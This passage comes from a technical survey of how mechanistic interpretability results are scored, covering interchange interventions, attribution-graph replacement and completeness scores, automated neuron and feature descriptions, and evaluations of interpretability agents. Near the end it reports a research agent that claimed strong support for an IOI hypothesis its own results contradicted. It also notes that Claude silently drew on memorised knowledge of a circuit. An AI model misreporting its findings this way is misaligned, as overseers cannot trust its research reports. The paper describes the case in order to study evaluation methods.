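The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as the rotations in DAS. The linear results on Pythia suggest that this removes much of the problem. Sutter and colleagues tend to see these results as support for linear representations, but admit that they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, so even these maps may have learned part of the task. There is also evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those.

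The map should be tested on inputs that differ from its training inputs in whatever it could have memorised. For IOI, this means at least the names and preferably the templates too. The near-perfect scores on IOI were measured on sentences held out from training, but those sentences used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA was low, so the map had evidently learned something about particular names and not a general variable for their order.

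Another useful check is to train the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights. If the IIA is 0.95 for the trained network and 0.93 for the random one, the score is almost no evidence of what training produced. If the random network scores no better than an inert location would, the map is probably not doing the task by itself. This comparison should use the same layer, number of dimensions and training data, since all three affect how much the map can learn.

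A more general option is to plot IIA against the complexity of the map. Researchers who train classifiers to read information from activations have faced the same trade-off for years and haven't agreed on how to settle it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because two algorithms fitted the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues perfectly even without a learned map. Anyone who reports a high IIA for one algorithm should also report the most plausible rival's score on the same test.

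## Scoring circuits built from learned features

Unlike attention heads and neurons, learned features belong to a network separate from the model, so a circuit made of them could describe that network better than it describes the model. The scores for such circuits measure how much of the model's computation the features account for.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces how a model makes a single prediction on a single prompt, such as completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic builds these graphs. They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In a per-layer transcoder, a feature writes only to the output of its own layer. They then replace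 all the MLP blocks with the cross-layer transcoder. For an 18-layer research model, the resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence.

That is too inaccurate for studying one prompt closely, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors to the values from the original model's run. They also add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token position. The corrected version matches the original's output exactly, however bad the transcoder is, so an ordinary faithfulness score would always be perfect.

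The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the output logits and the corrections, which are called error nodes. The edge from node $u$ to node $v$ has the weight

$$A_{v,u} = a_u\,w_{u\to v}$$

where $a_u$ is the activation of $u$ and $w_{u\to v}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Because attention is frozen, the input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph cannot explain where their content comes from.

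### The replacement and completeness scores

Both scores start by converting edge weights into shares. The share of $v$'s input that comes from $u$ is

$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'}|A_{v,u'}|}$$

To get the influence $I_u$ of a node on the output logit, one multiplies the shares along each path from the node to the logit and adds up the paths. The logit itself has an influence of 1. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give definitions that amount to

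$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e} I_e \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v I_v f_v}{\sum_v I_v}$$

The first sum runs over the token embeddings. A path that starts at an embedding can't pass through an error node, so the replacement score is the share of influence that travels from input to output entirely through features. The other sums run over the features and the logit, where $f_v$ is the share of $v$'s input that does not come from error nodes.

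Take a graph with one embedding, one error node, features F1 and F2, and a logit:

| Node | From embedding | From F1 | From F2 | From error node | Influence on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| F2 | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Logit | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

F1 supplies 0.4 of the logit's input directly and another $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ through F2, which gives it an influence of 0.65. The embedding reaches the logit only through F1, so the replacement score is $0.65 \times 0.8 = 0.52$. The completeness score is

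$$\frac{0.65\times 0.8 + 0.50\times 0.5 + 1\times 0.9}{0.65+0.50+1} = \frac{1.67}{2.15} = 0.78$$

The scores differ because completeness gives partial credit. Imagine walking backwards from the logit and choosing each step in proportion to the shares. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at an embedding. The completeness score is the proportion of steps that don't land on an error node. A walk can land on an error node only once, at its end, so

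$$1-\text{completeness} = \frac{1-\text{replacement}}{d}$$

where $d$ is the average number of steps, 2.15 in this example. The two scores are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. If path lengths stay the same, both rise and fall together, and the replacement score moves $d$ times as far.

The formula also shows that shorter paths raise the replacement score. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report replacement scores of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders, but completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78, respectively. The similar completeness scores mean that the two sets of features miss almost the same amount at each step. The replacement scores differ mostly because paths in the cross-layer graph have fewer steps where an error can enter.

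The completeness score has little to do with Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness for the IOI circuit, under which a circuit must also include the backup parts. An attribution graph normally shows only the features that are active on its prompt, so it can have a completeness score of 1 and still omit a backup feature that switches on only after a knockout. A standard graph also omits features that matter because they are inactive, such as the "can't answer" features that Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which stay off when the model recognises a name.

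### What a high score can hide

Because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, neither score falls when the important computation is in those patterns. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Its graph has edges from features for "Sally" to the output but does not show why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise shows the model copying the letter B from the right option but not how it identified that option as right. For IOI, a graph would miss how the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes many of their graphs "essentially useless".

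Some newer graphs include attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, now supports a method from the OpenMOSS group that adds attention nodes and traces why each one attends where it does. Scores for these graphs cover more of the computation, so they are not comparable with scores for graphs that freeze attention.

The formula's absolute values can also mislead. Suppose one feature adds 10 to a logit, another subtracts 10, and an error node adds 1. The features cancel out, so the error node supplies the whole net effect, yet features count for 20/21, or about 95%, of the logit's input.

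A more basic problem is that the transcoder may compute the right values differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model that computes logical functions by a known mechanism. The transcoder rewrote multi-step computations as sums of single-step ones, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps. Training encourages such shortcuts because it penalises active features, and a feature that writes directly to later layers can remove the need for another one in between. The replacement score makes this worse because it rewards the shorter path.

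Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example from a language model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen activating a feature for Denmark, after which the two groups of features reinforce each other across layers. The cross-layer graph collapses the chain of Copenhagen features into layer 1, so it no longer shows this mutual reinforcement. If the model works this way, the cross-layer graph is less accurate even though its paths are shorter.

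### Checking the graph by perturbing features

Researchers test whether the model follows the routes in the graph by changing a feature's activation in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. On the prompt "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final digit of 6. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

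These case studies are fairly lenient tests. The researchers usually changed several features together, checked mainly the direction of the effect, and tried several layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. A broader test ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of the ablation. This is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the model, but part of the agreement is nearly automatic, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same fixed weights that the graph uses. The informative cases are indirect, where changing feature A should change B, which should then change C.

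Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the corrected replacement model and the original model in the same way, then compared how their activations changed. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies grew substantially over later layers, especially in the size of the changes. So the graph may describe short stretches of the computation fairly well but long chains badly.

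These results don't track the replacement score. Larger transcoders had better replacement scores but slightly worse agreement under perturbation. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had comparable cosine similarities despite the large gap in their replacement scores. A higher replacement score is therefore little evidence that the features match the model's own computation more closely.

### How the number of active features affects the scores

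Scores vary considerably between setups. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues got replacement scores of around 0.6 on a Qwen model with 8 billion. They compared four ways of deciding which features are active, using the same 100 prompts for each:

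| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU activates a feature when its input exceeds a learned threshold. Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in each of the 36 layers, whereas Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest across all layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across layers and tokens during training, and uses thresholds after training. Unexplained variance is the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder does not reproduce.

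JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths that avoid error nodes. This is plausible, but they didn't test a JumpReLU transcoder with 360 active features, and its lead over the two methods below it is only about 0.01. BatchTopK also fits the explanation poorly, since it matches Per-Layer TopK's replacement score with fewer features and worse reconstruction. Reconstruction and replacement may diverge partly because unexplained variance weights every layer equally, while the replacement score gives more weight to errors that influence the output.

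The result for Cross-Layer TopK is more convincing. It beats Per-Layer TopK by 0.04 with the same number of active features and roughly the same average path length.

The number of active units matters when comparing replacement scores, and plain neurons are the clearest example. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that an attribution graph with all the MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because it leaves nothing for error nodes to carry, but is far too large to read. They therefore kept only the strongest neurons and compared them with transcoders at equal numbers of active units. Between 10 and 100 units, the transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not.

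In a different test, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the full MLP blocks with their strongest neurons and trained a linear map to correct the neurons' output. The model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original's than with transcoders, even though the neurons were worse at reconstructing the MLP outputs. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

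They also found that many transcoder features closely match individual neurons. These features account for over half of all feature activations in the late layers of several models. The same features recur across training runs, and they respond to small changes in the input much as the MLP block does. The remaining features vary more between runs and match the block's responses less well. The replacement score gives both kinds the same credit.

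### How the model, the prompt and pruning affect the scores

A transcoder can also become a worse fit when the model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) edited single facts in Gemma 2, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and kept using the unedited model's transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the median completeness score by about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts.

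Friedman and Song interpret the gap between the two drops as a sign that error nodes are absorbing what the transcoder can no longer model. The drops themselves suggest this, but the gap adds no evidence, because a fivefold difference would follow if paths average about five steps. Training the transcoder further on the edited model did not restore the replacement score, but that training used general wiki text, which presumably contained few examples of the edited fact. A lower score after an edit therefore need not mean that the model has become harder to interpret, which matters when comparing models.

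The scores also depend on the prompt. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that both scores rise as conversations get longer. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues show a malware request written in scrambled capitals, where almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what led the model to refuse. Low scores help detect such cases.

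Researchers usually prune a graph before reading it, and the scores can count the removed nodes as errors. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, completeness falls from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A pruned graph's score therefore depends on how many nodes someone was willing to read as well as on the quality of the features.

A smaller graph can be nearly as useful as a larger one for controlling the model. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their software sorted 458 features into groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin". The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human's version had 21 features, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30.

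Birardi and Paulo then used each version to redirect the model's answers for 49 other states to Austin. They suppressed features for the original state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, without freezing attention. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human ones and none with random features. Both versions took the features to suppress from the automatic groups, so the comparison tests only the choice of features to amplify. The human's 21 features worked almost as well for amplification, despite a much lower replacement score.

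## Scoring written descriptions of components

Readers of an attribution graph see labels such as "Texas" and "say Austin" instead of feature numbers, so a wrong label can mislead them even when the graph has good replacement and completeness scores. Language models write most of these labels and usually score them too.

### The common pipeline

Most systems follow the same four steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record the component's activation on every token.
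2. Show a language model, the explainer, some texts on which the component is active, and have it write a short description.
3. Give the description to a scorer, which may be the same language model, together with new texts but no activations. The scorer predicts where the component is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and score the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for learned features. They recorded activations on 10 million tokens and showed the explainer 40 excerpts for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. Each excerpt was only 32 tokens long,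 so the descriptions tend to miss features that depend on a longer passage. Rare features can also go undescribed because they never activate in the sample, as happened with about 15% of the 131,000 features in a dictionary for Gemma 2.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation, in which the scorer predicts how strongly the component activates on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the predictions $s_i$:

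$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 and the predictions are 0, 1, 7, 0, 0. Then

$$r = \frac{40}{\sqrt{48 \times 37.2}} = 0.95$$

Multiplying all the predictions by ten leaves the score at 0.95, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The scorer therefore has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their size.

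A prediction of only the 8, with zero everywhere else, scores 0.97 even though it misses the weaker activation completely. A prediction of only the 2 scores exactly 0, although it correctly identifies one of the two active tokens. Descriptions that capture a component's strongest activations therefore score well under simulation, even if they are wrong about the weak ones.

The choice of test texts adds to this bias. Researchers commonly mix texts that activate the component most strongly with random texts, and they use few of either because simulation takes a lot of compute. Bills and colleagues used five of each.

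Most neurons still scored poorly. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, according to Bau Lab's notes on the work, *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues then looked for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe. They started from a random direction in activation space, had GPT-4 describe it, and used gradients to rotate the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulated ones. The average rose to 0.718. This may mean that single neurons are the wrong unit to describe, an idea that also motivates learned features. But the search optimised the score directly, as distributed alignment search does, so a high score is weaker evidence.

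### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should mainly predict whether a learned feature is active, since the feature is inactive on nearly all text. Their two main scores treat this prediction as a yes-or-no question.

In detection, the scorer reads the description and five short excerpts, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the wrong examples, the feature is not active on the marked tokens. Both scores are usually reported as accuracy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) instead uses the area under the ROC curve, and attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the pipeline.

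Accuracy depends on the mix of test texts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, include detection among eight tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. Their test for each feature has 14 sequences, 10 chosen at random and 4 on which the feature is active. A scorer that always answers "no" is right on 10 of the 14, an accuracy of 71%, without using the description at all. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of active texts that the scorer finds and the share of inactive texts that it rejects:

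| Scorer's answers on the 14 sequences | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "No" every time | 71% | 50% |
| Finds 2 of the 4 active texts, no false alarms | 86% | 75% |
| Finds all 4 active texts, 3 false alarms | 79% | 85% |

An overly narrow description tends to produce answers like those in the second row, and an overly broad one produces answers like those in the third. The narrow description scores higher than the broad one on plain accuracy but lower on balanced accuracy.

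Paulo and colleagues test each feature on 100 active and 100 inactive texts, so the two measures are equal. Descriptions assigned to features at random had a median accuracy of 51% on both detection and fuzzing. Descriptions by Llama 3.1 had medians of 74% on detection and 76% on fuzzing, only about halfway between guessing and perfect prediction. Human descriptions of 100 features did about equally well.

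Even balanced accuracy can be a poor measure of how well a description works on ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of texts, and the scorer accepts all of these and 1% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 99.5%. But among 100,000 ordinary texts, it would accept the 100 where the feature is active and 999 where it is not, so more than 90% of the texts it accepts would be wrong.

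Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that if the test texts are drawn at random, in their natural proportions, the sample may contain no active text for a rare feature, which leaves the description untested. If the feature is active in one text out of 10,000, a random sample of 100 texts has a 1% chance of including an active one.

### When the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues computed several scores for the same 800 descriptions. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores. This makes sense because fuzzing and simulation both test which tokens activate the feature, whereas detection tests which texts do.

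One of their features, described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", is active on words like "is" in fairly formal sentences. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised the marked verbs. It scored only 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because nearly every text contains such verbs and the description is too vague about which ones count. Another feature is active on parts of web addresses that contain query parameters. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily tell a marked web address from other marked text but could not predict which parts of the address would activate the feature.

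A high fuzzing score combined with a low detection score suggests that the description identifies the right kind of token but the wrong context. Running both tests costs less than simulation. With Llama 3.1 as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing per 100,000 features, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation.

They also tried two cheaper or less direct scores. The embedding score uses a small model to turn the description and each text into vectors, and checks whether active texts are more similar to the description than inactive ones. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features. The surprisal score checks whether reading the description $z$ makes a text $x$ more predictable to a language model than reading a dummy description $\tilde z$ ("Various unrelated sentences"):

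$$\log p(x\mid z) - \log p(x\mid \tilde z)$$

A good description should help more with active texts than with inactive ones. Both scores report the area under the ROC curve.

People rated how well 81 descriptions fit particular texts so that the automated scores could be compared with human judgement. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with their ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Surprisal and embedding were much lower, at 0.34 and 0.32. Because the raters judged the fit to texts they were shown, they may have rated a description highly even if it also fits many texts on which the feature is inactive.

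### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every text that activates the feature, but low precision because it also covers many that don't. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall.

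EleutherAI considers simulation biased toward recall. The bias comes from the test texts. Those with the strongest activations all contain "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and few random texts contain "stop" at all, so the broad description makes almost no visible mistakes. Detection has the same weakness when the inactive texts are random, even if there are 100 of them. A harder test would include texts such as "the bus stop", which contain the right word in the wrong context. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such texts by looking for ones that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. They cite earlier work in which many descriptions did not distinguish similar features.

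The descriptions also depend on which examples the explainer sees. If it sees only the strongest activations, it tends to write narrow descriptions. In one case from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer saw only such examples and described a feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a broader description that included "buff" and "Buffy", and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples clearly concerned food, and the description scored 0.89. Random examples led to a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. On average, sampling from the whole range gave slightly better scores, but a test on only the strongest activations would not have shown this advantage.

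Purity asks how exclusively a component's strong activations belong to the described concept. With a chosen cutoff for "strong", one can compute it as

$$\text{purity} = \frac{\text{strongly activating texts that fit the description}}{\text{all strongly activating texts}}$$

If 18 of the 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly fit its description, its purity is 0.9. Purity can be low because the description is wrong or too narrow, or because the component responds to two unrelated concepts and the description mentions only one. Zhang and Wang's hypothetical feature, which is active on both "Socrates" and "Los Angeles", would have low purity under the description "Greek philosophers".

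The description "any text" has a purity of 1, so purity alone favors broad descriptions. One also needs to know how many of the texts that fit the description activate the component. A high cutoff also excludes the component's behavior at lower activations. Averaging over many cutoffs helps, but strong activations still count most if one ranks the texts from strongest to weakest activation.

The average score over a whole dictionary can also mislead someone judging a circuit. Zhang and Wang measured how much each feature contributes to the total activation on an input. In a typical dictionary of thousands of features, the ten most frequently active accounted for nearly 8% of the total. The features with the largest shares were also harder to describe. An average that counts every feature equally can therefore be high even when the features that contribute most have poor descriptions, so reporting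 scores for the features in the circuit is better.

### Testing the highest-scoring neuron descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked how much a high simulation score meant in the original work on GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, which put them among the best 0.6% of all the neurons.

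For each neuron, they tested the description in both directions. First, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. Then they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those tokens fit the description. The share of fitting phrases that activated the neuron is the precision, and the share of activating tokens that fit the description is the recall. (This recall is the same as purity with the cutoff at zero.)

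The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56 and had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect, so the low precision and recall are the more important result.

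Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get such a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five texts that activate the neuron most strongly all contain "2000", so only the five random texts can reveal that including "2001" is a mistake. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%. Writing test sentences from the description avoids this problem, because about half of them will contain "2001".

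They also tested whether the neurons cause the behaviour that their descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as responding to years, they would use prompts like "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes correctly. If the neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt containing a different year (an interchange intervention) should change the answer to match that year. They found little or no evidence of such effects.

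This second test is very demanding because it requires one neuron to change the answer by itself. If twenty neurons jointly represent the year, replacing any one of them may do nothing, even if every description is right. The result does refute the stronger claim that the model stores the concept in any single one of these neurons. The error rates come from neurons and a language model from 2023, so they may not apply to learned features described by current models. But newer explainers would not fix a test that contains too few difficult texts.

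### Scoring descriptions by effects

All the scores from simulation to purity test what activates a component, so they can't show what the component does to the output. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a post on the work by Bills and colleagues, mentions a neuron active on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The description "active on full stops" would score equally well in both cases. Bills and colleagues also experimented with scoring descriptions by ablation, but their main score used only inputs.

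Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no obvious pattern, except that a word about reputation is likely to come next. A description based on those texts had a detection score of only 0.6.

For such features they propose an intervention score. They amplify the feature while the model continues a prompt, and let the model continue the same prompt without the change. A language model then estimates how probable the description is given each continuation. With $z$ for the description, $t_{\text{steered}}$ for the text written with the feature amplified and $t_{\text{normal}}$ for the ordinary text, the score is

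$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid t_{\text{steered}}) - \log p(z\mid t_{\text{normal}})\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and continuations. If the log probability of the description "reputation" rises from −8 to −5, the score for that prompt is 3, which means that the description has become about 20 times as probable.

A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature easy to describe, because the model may repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the strength until the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention reaches a fixed value, and compare scores only at the same divergence.

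At the layer shown, features from a trained sparse autoencoder had higher intervention scores than features from a random one, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. The intervention score was also slightly negatively correlated with the fuzzing score. Many features that look uninterpretable from their inputs therefore have effects that a short description can capture. But the fuzzing score used descriptions written from inputs, and the intervention score used descriptions written from effects, so the correlation doesn't show how well a single description does on both tests.

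*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using an input score and an output score from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. For the input score, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature according to its description, as well as neutral texts. The description passes if the feature is more active on the first group. For the output score, a judge has to recognise which texts were written with the feature amplified. The judge usually chooses among three sets of texts, two of them written with other features amplified, so guessing scores about 33%.

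The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed at one layer of each of two models. Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. SAEExplainer, the method the paper introduces, feeds a feature's direction into a language model and trains that model to describe the feature.

| Source of the descriptions | Llama 3.1, input | Llama 3.1, output | Gemma 2 (9B), input | Gemma 2 (9B), output |
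|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles | 41.7 | 70.7 | 64.7 | 62.7 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-4o-mini | 49.0 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 57.3 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 86.3 | 64.0 |
| SAEExplainer | 68.0 | 76.0 | 84.3 | 72.3 |

On Llama, GPT-5's descriptions score 22 points higher than those from Activation Oracles on inputs and the same on outputs. On Gemma, SAEExplainer scores slightly lower than GPT-5 on inputs but 8 points higher on outputs. A researcher who picked an explainer by its input score could therefore get a worse account of the features' effects. At one layer of a larger Gemma model, input scores ranged from 27% to 51%, while output scores ranged only from 33% to 40%, barely above guessing.

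SAEExplainer's training makes its results on inputs harder to interpret. For each candidate description, a language model writes several texts, and the reward is the feature's highest activation on any of them. This encourages descriptions that include one very reliable trigger, whether or not they cover the feature's other uses. In one example, the description names the programming language Dart, two code libraries and several technical terms. A text that repeated these terms activated the feature at 135.5, compared with a listed maximum of 80.6. The Neuronpedia description, about web development and programming in general, led to a text that did not activate the feature. The example shows that the Dart description includes something that activates the feature, but not whether its list of terms is complete. The output score is a more independent check because the training did not reward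 it.

Output scores can also mislead, because they often involve amplifying a feature well beyond its usual range, which may affect parts of the network that the feature barely affects in an ordinary run. The label "say Austin" can correctly describe the effect of strong steering and still exaggerate the feature's role when the model answers a question about Texas. If the label appears in a circuit, one should also ablate the feature on the circuit's own prompts and check whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

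### Describing roles inside a circuit

A description of an attention head in a circuit usually has to cover more than the inputs that activate it. For an S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit, the description should state where the head attends, what information it passes on, and which later heads use that information. No standard score covers all of this, so researchers often check an automated system's conclusions against published human work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines that practice.

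The researchers built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it circuits that others had already found. For each component, the agent received example prompts and could look at attention patterns, convert the component's output into token probabilities, or patch activations between prompts. It proposed several hypotheses, designed experiments to choose between them, and repeated this until it settled on a description. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions. For comparison, a one-shot system received a fixed set of experimental results and had to write its description immediately.

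The six tasks were IOI in GPT-2 small and in Pythia 160M, Greater-than, acronyms, a question about the colour of an object, and a task that requires tracking which object is in which box. GPT-5, acting as the judge, matched each automated description to one of the human descriptions for that circuit. The match counted as correct if the human description was the one for the component's published group.

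Both systems did fairly well by this measure, though they rarely matched the human work perfectly. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component but did not consistently outperform the one-shot system. These results are hard to interpret for several reasons.

The judge chooses among only two to seven groups of components per circuit, so a vague description can still be matched to the right one. In Greater-than, one group contains only MLP blocks and the other only attention heads, so a description might be matched correctly just because it reflects which type of component it is about. Matching also doesn't test whether a description gets the details of the mechanism right. GPT-5's description of the S-inhibition heads gets their mechanism wrong, but a judge could easily match it to the right group.

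**The published descriptions can be wrong.** Human researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia 160M a previous token head. The agent did not consistently find this pattern, which prompted a check of 150 ordinary texts. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still be accurate for the IOI sentences it was about, but it describes the head poorly in general.

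The evidence from the box task is stronger because it uses the task's own prompts. Earlier work had labelled 40 heads in a Llama model "value fetchers", meaning they find the object in the requested box and copy it to the output. In a test on 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object more than half of the time, and one did so on 2% of prompts. When the researchers converted another head's output into token probabilities, the most likely token was one of the wrong objects in 66% of cases. Some heads fit the label well, including one that attended to the right object 90% of the time. For heads that fit poorly, an agent that gave a more accurate description than the published label would lose points for disagreeing with it.

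**The language model may recall or guess the answer.** When asked about the IOI circuit without any experimental results, Claude listed the groups of heads, their roles and most of their positions in the network. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to miss because, during the experiments, it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still made mistakes. For the box task, Claude did not recognise the published circuit but guessed a similar procedure from a single example prompt.

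To test whether the systems used the evidence, the researchers mixed the results of the IOI experiments with randomly shuffled copies. Performance barely changed at first, then dropped sharply once the shuffled share exceeded 70%. The systems were therefore not relying only on memorized knowledge of the circuit, but the test doesn't show that they could have found the right descriptions without it. Heavily shuffled results may contradict what a model has memorized and cause it to answer incorrectly, while half-shuffled results still contain much of the original pattern. A cleaner test would use networks built with a new, unpublished mechanism.

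**A correct answer can come from bad research.** Comparing final descriptions doesn't reward good experiments or penalise conclusions that the experiments contradict. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) addresses this by checking an agent's code and results as well as its report. In one IOI example, the agent reported strong support for its hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than a random circuit. A judge that read only the report might well have accepted the agent's claim.

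### Swapping components that should do the same job

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also proposes a score that needs no human descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. The researchers exchange the weights that determine where each head attends (its query and key weights, or QK) and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes (its output and value weights, or OV). They measure the change in the next-token probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

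$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\Big)$$

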